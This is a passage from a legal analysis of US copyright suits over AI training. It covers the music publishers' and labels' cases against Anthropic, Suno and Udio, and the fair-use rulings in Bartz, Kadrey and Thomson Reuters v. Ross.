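On 4 November, Judge Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but let the publishers amend their complaint and try again. In its summary of the ruling, Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* refers broadly to claims that they "ripped off lyrics from over 20,000 songs". This could suggest that the whole suit had failed, but the defendants had asked for much less. Their motions of 3 August, which PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss* (2026) describes, challenged only three claims:

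- **Copying in Claude's outputs.** Anthropic argued that the publishers had not given a single example of an output that reproduced any of the 20,517 works.
- **Removal of copyright management information (CMI).** This means details such as a songwriter's name or a copyright notice. Anthropic argued that the law only forbids removing them from a complete work, which here would be a full composition, and that the publishers never alleged it had those.
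- **Direct infringement by Amodei.** His lawyers argued that the complaint contained no facts showing that he had copied anything himself. The publishers answered that a chief executive is directly liable for copying that he authorises or directs, and alleged that he had told employees to torrent the books.

If Judge Lee granted exactly what the defendants asked for, these are the claims she dismissed. The grounds listed are the defendants' arguments, and her reasons may have been different. Neither motion asked her to dismiss the claims that Anthropic torrented the songbooks and copied lyrics for training, or the claim that Amodei contributed to infringement by others. If she went no further than the motions, the part of the suit that most resembles the OpenAI case remains.

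The publishers have recovered from a similar setback before. In their first suit, Judge Lee dismissed their secondary liability and CMI claims, also with leave to amend. She let the rewritten claims proceed in October 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). An example of Claude reproducing one of the 20,517 works would answer Anthropic's main objection to the output claim. The CMI claim will be harder to save because the law has changed since then.

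### Other publishers against Anthropic

In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose precedents bind Judge Lee, upheld the dismissal of programmers' CMI claims in *Doe v. GitHub*, a dispute over an AI model that writes computer code. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) explains that the court treated the model's outputs as new works, from which nobody had removed any CMI. In the publishers' first suit, Anthropic told Judge Lee about the decision the next day. It now also relies on the decision against the publisher BMG.

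BMG's suit concerns 493 compositions. Anthropic has asked Judge Lee to dismiss the CMI claim, and the output claim for any Claude model released after the publishers' first suit began in October 2023. It has not sought to dismiss BMG's claims about training. Anthropic points out that BMG's six examples of copied lyrics all come from an investigator's 2023 statement in the first suit, and that BMG itself describes the later models as having stronger guardrails. If Anthropic is right, claims about outputs will get harder to prove as developers improve their filters. Filters don't affect the copies a developer made for training, so publishers suing over newer models will depend more on claims about those copies.

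The publishing arms of Sony Music and Warner have also sued Anthropic, so all three major music publishers are now in court against it. They accuse it of a "brazen campaign" to take lyrics and sheet music by scraping websites, using datasets and "destructively scanning" printed music, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*. Destructive scanning means cutting up a printed book to photograph its pages. The scanning claim could be harder for the publishers to win than a piracy claim, because a company can buy a songbook lawfully before scanning it, which would leave the court to judge only the copying.

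Smaller owners are filing similar suits. Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog* reported that in October a music holdings company also accused Anthropic of pirating songs, training Claude on them and removing their copyright management information (CMI).

### The labels against Suno

The record labels' suits concern audio. In June 2024, the three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Massachusetts. Suno turns a written description into a finished track, with voices and instruments. Warner has settled, while Universal and Sony are continuing the case.

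The first complaint named 560 recordings. The labels say that this was only a sample, because Suno would not tell them what it had trained on. Once they got access to its training data through the litigation, they asked to add 61,026 works. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused on 18 August 2026 and suggested a separate suit, which the labels filed on 18 September over 60,202 recordings. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) sets out their three claims:

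1. Suno infringed the copyright in recordings made since 1972.
2. It infringed the rights in older recordings. Federal copyright did not originally cover these, but Congress gave them similar protection in 2018 and made fair use available as a defence.
3. It broke section 1201(a) of the copyright statute by getting around technical protection on YouTube, where it obtained many of the recordings.

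The labels also want to extend their claims to Suno's newer products. They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train its v6 models on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026).

In its answer of 20 October, Suno admits that it built its models by showing a program millions of recordings, and that it took training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free video downloader, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It denies that any of this was unlawful. Its first defence is fair use. It argues that any copying took place in a "back-end" process that the public never sees and served to make a new product.

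Suno may win with that defence, but its admission means the labels no longer have to prove that it downloaded music from YouTube. Suno does say it doesn't know whether the labels own all of the recordings they list.

On 30 October, Suno asked Judge Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on summary judgment in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports Suno's argument that both suits involve the same facts, claims and defences, so the first could settle whether training was fair use, whether the labels' dilution theory holds, and whether section 1201(a) covers YouTube's protection. The request had good prospects because the judge had written in August that a parallel suit could wait for the fair use ruling.

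On the same day, he set 22 June 2027 as the deadline for summary judgment motions in the first suit, so a fair use ruling about Suno is unlikely before the second half of that year.

### Sony against Udio, and YouTube's rolling cipher

Udio is a similar song generator that former Google DeepMind researchers launched in April 2024 through their company, Uncharted Labs. According to McKool Smith, the labels prompted it with descriptions of popular recordings by decade, topic, genre and artist, and they allege that it produced tracks strongly resembling those recordings. Universal and Warner have since settled, and Music Business Worldwide listed Sony as still suing in August 2026. The case is before Judge Alvin Hellerstein in the same New York trial court as the OpenAI litigation, so the Second Circuit's precedents bind the judges in both cases.

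Sony also accuses Udio of circumvention, and the two sides have argued in detail about YouTube's "rolling cipher". YouTube makes its player work out a changing code before it can fetch the sound in a video, rather than giving the web browser a fixed address for the file. Programs such as YT-DLP work out the same code and save the file to disk.

Section 1201(a) forbids people to get around a technical measure that controls *access* to a copyrighted work. The statute does not ban getting around a measure that only prevents *copying*, though it restricts the sale of tools for that purpose. Udio argues that the rolling cipher is a copy control, so Section 1201(a) does not forbid bypassing it. Sony cites *Cordova v. Huneault*, in which another court let a similar claim go ahead. According to McKool Smith, Udio replies that the court did not consider the difference between access and copying.

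Udio's argument is intuitive, since anyone can play most YouTube videos for free and the cipher does not stop them. But the statute defines an access control as a measure that requires some information or process, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Sony can argue that the cipher fits this definition because YouTube lets people hear the music through its player without giving them the file. The answer will also matter in Massachusetts, where the labels make the same claim against Suno.

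### Lyrics, recordings and the right to imitate

The suits against Anthropic resemble the OpenAI case in most respects, but lyrics are short, and the words of a hit may appear on hundreds of websites, so a model is more likely to memorise and recite a famous chorus than a chapter of a novel. A user who gets the full lyric has all the words the publisher sells, whereas the longest passage in the authors' tests of OpenAI's models was a small fraction of a novel. The publishers use this difference to argue that the two 2025 California rulings in favour of AI companies do not apply to them, because the book authors in those cases showed no infringing outputs.

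Suno and Udio differ more from OpenAI because they train on songs to make songs. They can't cite uses such as programming or office work, so they have to argue that making new songs is a different purpose from selling existing ones.

Section 114(b) of the copyright statute creates a difficulty specific to the labels, because it leaves people free to imitate a recording. A label's rights do not extend to a new recording made entirely of other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording". A band can therefore record a note-perfect imitation of a hit without asking the label. It must still pay the song's publisher, because the copyright in the musical work has no such exception. But it doesn't need the publisher's permission if the song has already been released, since section 115 lets anyone release a cover by giving notice and paying a statutory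 royalty.

The labels could try to sue over a sound-alike Suno track anyway, by arguing that the statute requires the sounds to be made independently and that a model built from their recordings doesn't do that. But this would be difficult to establish for a track in which no listener could find any copied audio. The resemblance the labels found in Udio's tracks is therefore more useful as evidence of what Udio trained on than as proof that the tracks infringe. Section 114(b) does not, however, protect a track that reproduces part of the original recording.

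Section 114(b) does not excuse the training copies either. Suno downloaded complete recordings, and those files duplicate the original sounds exactly. A human imitator can learn a song by listening to it, without copying the recording.

Suno can still use section 114(b) when the court considers market harm. It can argue that if Congress decided that imitations may compete freely with the original recording, copyright law should not count the sales a label loses to them as harm. The labels can reply that Congress allowed the imitation but did not allow anyone to copy the recordings to produce it. That reply answers a claim that the training copies were lawful because the resulting tracks are. It is less effective on the amount of harm, because a label would lose the same sales to a sound-alike track whether or not its maker had copied anything.

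### Do these suits all turn on fair use?

In the suits against Suno, Udio and Anthropic, the claims about training depend mainly on whether training is fair use. A defendant who established fair use would defeat those claims, and if the defence failed, the plaintiff would have overcome the largest obstacle. Music Business Worldwide writes that the suits depend on this question, and Brittain expected it to be the deciding one in AI cases generally, but that is partly or wholly wrong for the claims that aren't about training.

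**Unlawful acquisition.** Anthropic can plead fair use for torrenting too, but the court may have to judge the download separately from the training. Judge Alsup did this in 2025, finding that training on books was fair use but keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, although it had won on training. The music publishers' second suit likewise challenges the downloading separately from the training. The publishers may also have a claim for distribution, because BitTorrent software normally uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads, and it's hard to see why a developer would need to upload songbooks to other users to train a model.

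A court could find that training Claude was fair use and still hold Anthropic liable for lyrics in Claude's outputs. Fair use is only one of the defences to a claim over outputs. The judge may first have to decide whether the user or Anthropic made the copy and, in the newer suits, whether the publishers can identify any output that copied their lyrics.

**Removal of CMI.** This claim depends indirectly on fair use. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant removed the information deliberately and knew, or had reason to know, that this would enable or conceal infringement. If the training was fair use, it was not infringement, so removing a songwriter's name before training would not have concealed infringement. The claim can also fail for reasons unrelated to fair use, as it did in *Doe v. GitHub*.

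The circumvention claim is the least likely to depend on fair use, because getting around an access control violates section 1201(a) whatever the person does with the work afterwards. The Second Circuit took that view in 2001 in a case about software for unlocking DVDs, and its decision binds Judge Hellerstein in the Udio case. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, was more generous to defendants in 2004 and required a reasonable connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. Neither decision binds Judge Saylor in the Suno case, so Suno could still argue that its downloads were lawful if the training was fair use. It also argues that the labels have no standing to bring the claim.

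A fair use ruling would not settle every issue in the training claims. Suno also pleads that the labels have misused their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music, that some of their registrations are invalid and that they sued too late over some recordings. If Judge Saylor rejected its fair use defence, Suno could still rely on those arguments, and the labels would still have to prove that they own each of the 60,202 recordings on their list.

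## What have US courts decided so far about training on copyrighted works?

US judges have ruled on fair use in three AI training disputes, none of them about music. In June 2025, two judges in San Francisco held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books was fair use. In September 2026, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* that training a legal search engine on a competitor's case summaries was not fair use. None of these rulings binds Judge Stein, whose court follows the Second Circuit, but briefs before him rely on each of them.

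No similar rulings followed the two book rulings in the next sixteen months. On 29 October 2026, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, cited only those two to Judge Stein as holding that training a language model on books is fair use.

This is how the four factors came out. The *Bartz* column covers only the copies Anthropic made for training.

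| | Bartz v. Anthropic | Kadrey v. Meta | Thomson Reuters v. Ross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Trial court, California | Trial court, California | Third Circuit, affirming a Delaware trial court |
| Works | Books | Books | Summaries of points of law |
| First factor (purpose) | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured Meta | Favoured Thomson Reuters |
| Second factor (nature of the work) | Favoured the authors | Favoured the authors | Favoured Ross at trial |
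| Third factor (amount) | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured Meta | Favoured Ross at trial |
| Fourth factor (market) | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured Meta, on the evidence | Favoured Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the company had obtained their books both by downloading pirated copies and by scanning print ones. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate collections, at least five million of them from LibGen. It later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, and in 2024 it started buying millions of print books instead, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the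 paper away. Anthropic put the scans and the pirated files into one central library, which it meant to keep forever, and picked sets of books from it to train successive versions of Claude.

Anthropic told Judge William Alsup that it had copied the books for a single use, training. The authors said that building the library was a use in its own right. Alsup agreed with them about that and decided three things separately:

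1. The training was fair use, and "exceedingly transformative". Anthropic had used the books to work out statistical relationships between pieces of text, so that a model could write new text in reply to a user.
2. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for a more modest reason. Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one that took up less space and was easier to search, and it had not given copies to anyone else.
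3. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. All four factors counted against Anthropic here, and Alsup sent this part of the case to trial.

On the fourth factor, the judge found that the training did not displace demand for the originals (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025, *District Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Works to Train Large Language Models*). He found that the pirated library did displace demand, because Anthropic could have bought the books it took.

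Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training despite some unhelpful evidence about its motives. Anthropic had come to value books like the authors' most highly for their creative expression, and its customers wanted Claude to write as compellingly as those authors did. The music groups would need similar evidence to show that OpenAI copied novels to produce fiction, but it was not enough in *Bartz*.

The judge also assumed, in the authors' favour, that the trained models had memorised the books almost word for word. This did not change the result, because Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user infringing text. The lack of that allegation is the main limit on the ruling, since Alsup did not consider a claim by a plaintiff who can show copied lyrics or passages in a product's output.

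### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic never went to trial over the pirated library. Alsup let the authors represent a class of copyright owners whose books the company had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi. US courts can award statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, with the maximum available only for wilful infringement. The class covered about 480,000 books after duplicates and books without timely copyright registration were removed from the seven million. Anthropic therefore faced possible damages of between $360 million and $72 billion.

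Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated files. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026. The payment is about $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees, and authors often have to share it with their publishers.

Anthropic had already won on training and was paying for the piracy, so Mills isn't quite right to call the sum a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that bought its books, scanned them and trained on the scans would owe their authors nothing beyond the purchase price. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review his reasoning.

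### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in a similar case in the same court. Thirteen authors, mostly well-known novelists, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books.

Meta first tried to buy licences for books, according to the Northern District of California's decision in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Meta found that individual authors, rather than publishers, usually held the right to license books for training, and only one publisher quoted a price. In spring 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from LibGen instead. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several pirate libraries.

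Both the authors and Meta asked for summary judgment. Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative and the amount it copied reasonable for that purpose, so the first and third factors favoured Meta. The second factor favoured the authors. Chauvet and Lam (2025), in *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works*, note that the authors therefore needed to win decisively on the fourth factor, market harm.

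The authors made two arguments about harm, and Chhabria called both "clear losers". They said that Llama could reproduce passages from their books, but nobody had got it to produce more than about 50 words from any of them. They also said they had lost licence fees for training, but he held that the law did not entitle them to that market. He thought they might have won with a different argument, that Meta had built a product likely to flood the market with similar books. But they had barely raised this argument, known as market dilution, and offered no evidence for it.

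Chhabria nevertheless opened his order by asking whether it is illegal to train generative AI on protected works without permission, and answered that "in most cases the answer will likely be yes". He thinks market harm matters more than purpose, so even a highly transformative use can be unfair, and he expects generative AI to do a lot of harm to many markets. He still ruled for Meta because he had to decide on the record in front of him, and a judge can't use a general expectation about AI as proof that Llama had reduced, or would reduce, sales of these thirteen authors' books.

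Although Meta had the burden of proving fair use, the lack of evidence on dilution counted against the authors. Meta had produced evidence that its training did not harm their sales, and they had no evidence of dilution to set against it, so there was no factual dispute for a jury to resolve. In the passage that Sookman (2025) quotes, Chhabria concluded that on this record the fourth factor "can only favor Meta".

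His order therefore helps both sides in the OpenAI case. OpenAI can cite the holding that training on books was highly transformative and, on the evidence presented, fair. The plaintiffs can cite the reasoning, including his prediction, quoted in Publishers Weekly, that plaintiffs "will often win" if they have better evidence of market effects. The prediction carries less legal weight than the holding because it was not necessary to the decision. No court has yet ruled against a generative AI developer on the basis of market effects.

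Chhabria also rejected as "ridiculous" the warning that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology. He wrote that a developer that loses on fair use will often just have to pay for a licence, and will have to stop only if it cannot or will not pay.

The judgment bound only the thirteen authors because the case was not a class action. It left open their claim that Meta had distributed books to other people while torrenting them. Chhabria dismissed their claim that Meta had removed copyright management information from the books, because he had found the training to be fair use.

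### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. In 2020, before ChatGPT was released, it sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up with a competing search engine. Ross closed its service the next year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, but the litigation went on.

Ross's software did not write anything. A lawyer typed in a question, and it returned relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody can copyright. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, sets out how Ross trained it:

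1. Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question.
2. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, using thousands of them, because a headnote was an easy starting point for a question.
3. Under each question they put four to six passages from judicial opinions and labelled them "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
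4. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable form, and the software learned from them what a good answer looks like.

The copying was confined to the training material, and users of the finished product never saw a headnote. The case therefore matters to AI companies that say their own models involve copying only in training.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first thought that a jury should decide whether Ross's use was fair, but he reversed himself in February 2025 in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025). He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the underlying opinions and found that Ross had infringed 2,243 of them. For those headnotes, the memo's question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the wording of the underlying opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. According to the law firm Klehr Harrison, he decided the first and fourth fair use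 factors for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross, and treated the fourth as the most important.

Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. In June 2026 its lawyer told the Third Circuit (2026) that Ross should win under the court's decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes*. Two months earlier, the court had found fair use in that case, which concerned a website that publishes building codes adopted as law. But Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, reported that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative.

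The appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the decision as the first of its kind from a US appeals court. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

Ross argued that training software is a different purpose from summarising cases for lawyers. The court accepted that training was an intermediate step and "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But Ross took that step to benefit a legal research platform, and Westlaw is one too. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the use was "minimally transformative at best".

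The evidence that Ross could substitute for Westlaw was unusually direct. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. The authors suing Meta had no comparable evidence of substitution.

**Licensing.** According to Mills, the court also found that a market in licences to train AI on headnotes was growing fast. Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train its own AI search feature, and the court held that a lack of licences to other companies did not prove there was no market. The Third Circuit and the California judges disagree on this point, since Chhabria held that authors have no right to a market in training licences.

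Mills reads the decision as a general rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court's own summary is narrower, relying on the creativity of the headnotes, Ross's aim of competing directly, and the "highly similar purpose" of its use. A developer could therefore lose on licensing and still win overall if its purpose were different enough.

The Third Circuit did not decide whether training generative AI is fair use. The court said that Ross's software would not create any new expression, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that it "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case. Law360 also reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in generative AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

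### Should generative AI companies worry about Ross?

The Copyright Alliance thinks the fair use analysis in *Thomson Reuters* should worry generative AI defendants (Madigan, 2026). Its brief in the OpenAI case cites the decision in arguing that AI training has no transformative purpose.

The ruling still helps copyright owners because the court judged the training by the product it was for, as the music groups want Judge Stein to do with OpenAI's. The court also gave little weight to the fact that Ross's users did not see the headnotes. This suggests that Suno's similar argument about "back-end" copying will not be enough if the finished product competes with the originals.

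OpenAI has a stronger fair use argument than Ross did. Ross trained on a competitor's material to build a competing product, while people use ChatGPT for many things that a novel or newspaper can't do. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both found training transformative because the resulting models could produce new text, which Ross's software couldn't. A judge could accept all three decisions by distinguishing models that generate new text from software that doesn't.

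But software's ability to write could also count against its developer. Ross lost even though its software produced nothing that a lawyer could read in place of a headnote. A copyright owner can fairly ask why a company should do better when its software writes stories or songs that people might choose over the originals. Bibas's 2025 ruling also did not address generative AI, and Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, complained that it never explained why generative AI should be different.

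The Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, thinks the court was wrong. In its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen writes that the decision misapplies merger and does a disservice to fair use. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect the wording of an idea if there are only a few ways to express it. For example, if a court holds that a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, an editor has few ways to summarise that accurately, and owning the summary would come close to owning the law. On this view, Ross should have won without needing a fair use defence.

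The court found that the editors did have choices, since they decided which issue each headnote should cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to put the point concisely. Copyright law sets a low bar for originality, so these choices were enough. Hansen's position is easier to sympathise with when a headnote closely follows the judge's language than when an editor wrote it from scratch, and Bibas had tried to limit his ruling to headnotes that differed from the opinions.

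The dispute over merger matters little for music or fiction, because nobody argues that a song's lyrics are the only way to express its idea. If anything, songs and novels get stronger protection than headnotes under the second fair use factor. The relevant part of Hansen's criticism for the OpenAI case concerns fair use, where the main question is how far the decision extends beyond direct competitors. Suno and Udio train on music and sell music, so they are closer to Ross's position than OpenAI is. However, their cases are in Massachusetts and New York, where the Third Circuit's decisions are persuasive but not binding.

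### Does it matter if the copies were pirated?

OpenAI downloaded books from LibGen in 2018 and 2019, so Judge Stein will have to decide what difference a pirated source makes. He can choose among several approaches, which could lead to different results.

Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification. He also suggested a stricter rule, under which pirating an otherwise available book is "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the company trains on it immediately and then throws it away (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). But he said he did not need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept pirated books it did not intend to train on again.

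As the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points out, Chhabria took a different approach and considered piracy within the fair use analysis of the training. In his view, Meta downloaded the books to train on them, so the court had to judge the download in light of that purpose. Piracy could still count against a developer, for instance if it was a sign of bad faith or helped keep the pirate libraries running. The authors had not shown enough of either to change the result.

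The Copyright Alliance wants Judge Stein to give piracy much more weight. It argues that knowingly using pirated sources "should weigh heavily against fair use", and cites *NXIVM v. Ross Institute*, a 2004 Second Circuit decision about a leaked training manual. That decision binds him but gives the Alliance only modest support. The Second Circuit said that judges should consider a defendant's bad faith, but still found that the first fair use factor favoured the defendants.

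Sag, whose brief supports neither party, argues that an unsavoury source matters only under the fourth fair use factor, as a form of market harm. On this view, it is not a separate use and does not count against the developer's purpose. If a company could have bought a book but pirated it instead, the author and publisher lost a sale. This ties the objection to a loss that a court can measure. The drawback for authors is that the loss may be very small, since the price of one copy is unlikely to outweigh a highly transformative purpose.

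If Judge Stein follows Alsup's stricter rule, the authors could win their claim over OpenAI's downloads even if the training was fair use. Alsup's actual holding would help them less, because it concerned a library that Anthropic kept for general purposes, while OpenAI deleted its LibGen files in 2022. The authors would want evidence that OpenAI used or kept the files for something other than training. Under Chhabria's approach or Sag's, the downloads would probably be fair use if the training was.

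Alsup's approach seems most convincing when a company keeps pirated books after training on them, since the training can't justify copies that aren't needed for it. The download is harder to separate from the training if a company copies a book once, trains on it and deletes it. But if the training excuses the download in that case, developers have little reason to pay for books they can get for free.

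How much OpenAI could owe depends on how many authors can claim. At the rate Anthropic paid, the 194 books in the authors' current motion would cost OpenAI about $600,000. The authors want to represent a much larger class, and Anthropic's settlement over its downloads reached $1.5 billion because of the size of the class.

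## Is training a model a new purpose or a substitute for the original?

Training a model can be both. A company that trains a language model on novels uses them in a way no reader does, but the resulting product may also write novels. Judge Stein has to decide how much each of those facts matters under the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use. Both sides argue from the same three precedents. The oldest concerned a pop song, and none involved AI.

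### From a parody to 20 million scanned books

In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew released a crude parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The song's publisher, Acuff-Rose Music, had refused permission, and it sued. An appeals court ruled for the publisher, mainly because the group had copied for profit. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It told judges to ask whether a new work merely replaces the original or adds something new, "with a further purpose or different character". The Court called the second kind of use transformative, a term it took from a 1990 article by the judge Pierre Leval. It said that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature counts.

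The Court also explained that a parodist may copy from a song because listeners have to recognise what the parody mocks. Someone who borrows a famous tune to mock something else has a weaker justification, because they don't need that particular song. But the Court sent the case back instead of ruling outright for 2 Live Crew, partly because nobody had offered evidence on whether the parody would hurt the market for a non-parody rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", which Acuff-Rose could have licensed.

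*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) applied the idea to mass copying. The Authors Guild, which is now suing OpenAI, had sued Google for scanning more than 20 million library books, many still in copyright, so that people could search their text. Searching for a word in a book brought up at most three snippets of about three lines each. The Second Circuit, in an opinion by Leval, held that this was fair use even though Google had copied every page, because the search tool gave the public information about the books while showing very little of their text.

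Authors Guild v. Google is OpenAI's best precedent, because it binds Judge Stein and allowed a profitable company to copy whole books. OpenAI points out that Judge Leval's opinion approved of researchers using Google's scans to study "word frequencies, syntactic patterns, and thematic markers". The Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs answer that Google built an index, which can't produce a competing book. They add that the Second Circuit said the case tested the boundaries of fair use.

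### How Warhol tightened the test

In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith to use her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for one illustration. Andy Warhol made the illustration, and then fifteen more works from the same photograph. When Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them, *Orange Prince*, to the publisher Condé Nast for a magazine cover, and Goldsmith got nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had turned a portrait into a comment on celebrity.

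The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). New meaning was not enough, because both images served substantially the same purpose, illustrating a magazine story about Prince. The Court considered only the 2016 licence and gave no opinion on whether Warhol could lawfully make the picture or a museum could display it. It also said that transformation is a matter of degree, which judges must weigh against the commercial character of the use. If the copier's purpose is close to that of the original, the copier needs a particularly good reason for copying.

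The Copyright Alliance argues that *Warhol* significantly undermines the older technology cases on which OpenAI relies. That seems overstated for *Authors Guild v. Google*, which the Supreme Court cited in *Warhol* without criticism. In 2025 Leval, writing for the Second Circuit in *Romanova v. Amilus*, still recognised giving the public valuable information "without allowing public access to the copy" as a justification for copying. *Warhol* did change how precisely a defendant has to describe its purpose, which is where the parties disagree most.

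### One lyric and one news article

Suppose a developer trains a general chatbot on a breakup ballad's lyrics and a newspaper report that a city council has voted to close a library.

Described broadly, the developer's purpose in copying both the lyric and the article was to learn patterns of language. The lyric contains rhymes, slang and contractions, and the article shows how English sentences report a vote. The songwriter wrote the lyric for people to sing and hear, and the reporter wrote the article to inform readers. Neither of those purposes has much to do with adjusting numbers in a model, so both uses look transformative.

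The same copying can also be described more narrowly, as copying each text to make more works of the same kind. People ask the chatbot for breakup ballads, and it writes them. That is the songwriter's own purpose, so under this description the use of the lyric no longer looks transformative.

It is harder to argue that training a model on a newspaper article about a library closure serves the same purpose as the article. A model that finished training in spring cannot report a vote held that autumn. If someone asks years later why the library closed, the chatbot can pass on the facts, but the newspaper never owned those. To find a shared purpose, a judge would have to treat supplying information as the relevant purpose, regardless of whose words convey it. The argument is much stronger if the chatbot fetches the article on the day it appears and summarises it for someone who would otherwise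 have read it.

| Use | Broad description | Narrow description | Does the result flip? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the lyric | Learning how English works, a new purpose | Writing lyrics, the same purpose | Yes |
| Training on the article | Learning how English works, a new purpose | Supplying news, but only old news | Only if supplying facts counts |
| Fetching the article the same day | Finding facts for a researcher, a new purpose | Telling people today's news, the same purpose | Yes |

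Precedent offers some guidance on which description to use. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an oil company photocopied journal articles for its scientists and called the purpose research. The Second Circuit found that the scientists were mostly building their own collections of articles, and it warned that accepting the company's label would stretch transformative use "beyond recognition". In the Google case, the same court accepted the broader description that Google was helping people find books, and Google's users did receive that help.

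Both decisions suggest that a judge should describe the purpose of copying by what it provides to users rather than by the company's general ambitions. ChatGPT provides its users with computer code, letters and summaries, but also lyrics and stories. On that approach, training a general chatbot on a lyric is partly transformative, and the first factor may favour OpenAI only moderately.

### The case for transformation

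Sag argues that copying does not replace the original if it never communicates the original expression to a new audience, and that such copying is fair use unless it significantly harms the market. Courts have accepted this kind of copying for about two decades in cases on book search and plagiarism detection, and earlier in cases on taking software apart to make compatible products. On this view, the two 2025 California rulings for AI companies did not depart much from earlier decisions.

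As evidence of its intentions, OpenAI cites its research papers from before the lawsuit, which describe the aim as capturing the structure of language over longer passages and improving performance on new text. Over a billion people now use its models, many for tasks unrelated to books. OpenAI also cites *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court excused Google's copying of part of the Java programming platform because it helped programmers create new applications. OpenAI argues that helping people write should count in favour of fair use for the same reason.

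The obvious objection is that the software in those cases, such as the plagiarism detector, did not produce rivals to the works it copied. Sag and OpenAI reply that copyright has never protected an author from new works that don't copy protected expression. This is a good answer to a claim that the new works infringe, but it is less complete on the first factor, because under *Warhol* judges must consider the risk of substitution, and a defendant can create that risk without repeating a sentence. *Google v. Oracle* also concerned functional code, which copyright protects less strongly than fiction or lyrics.

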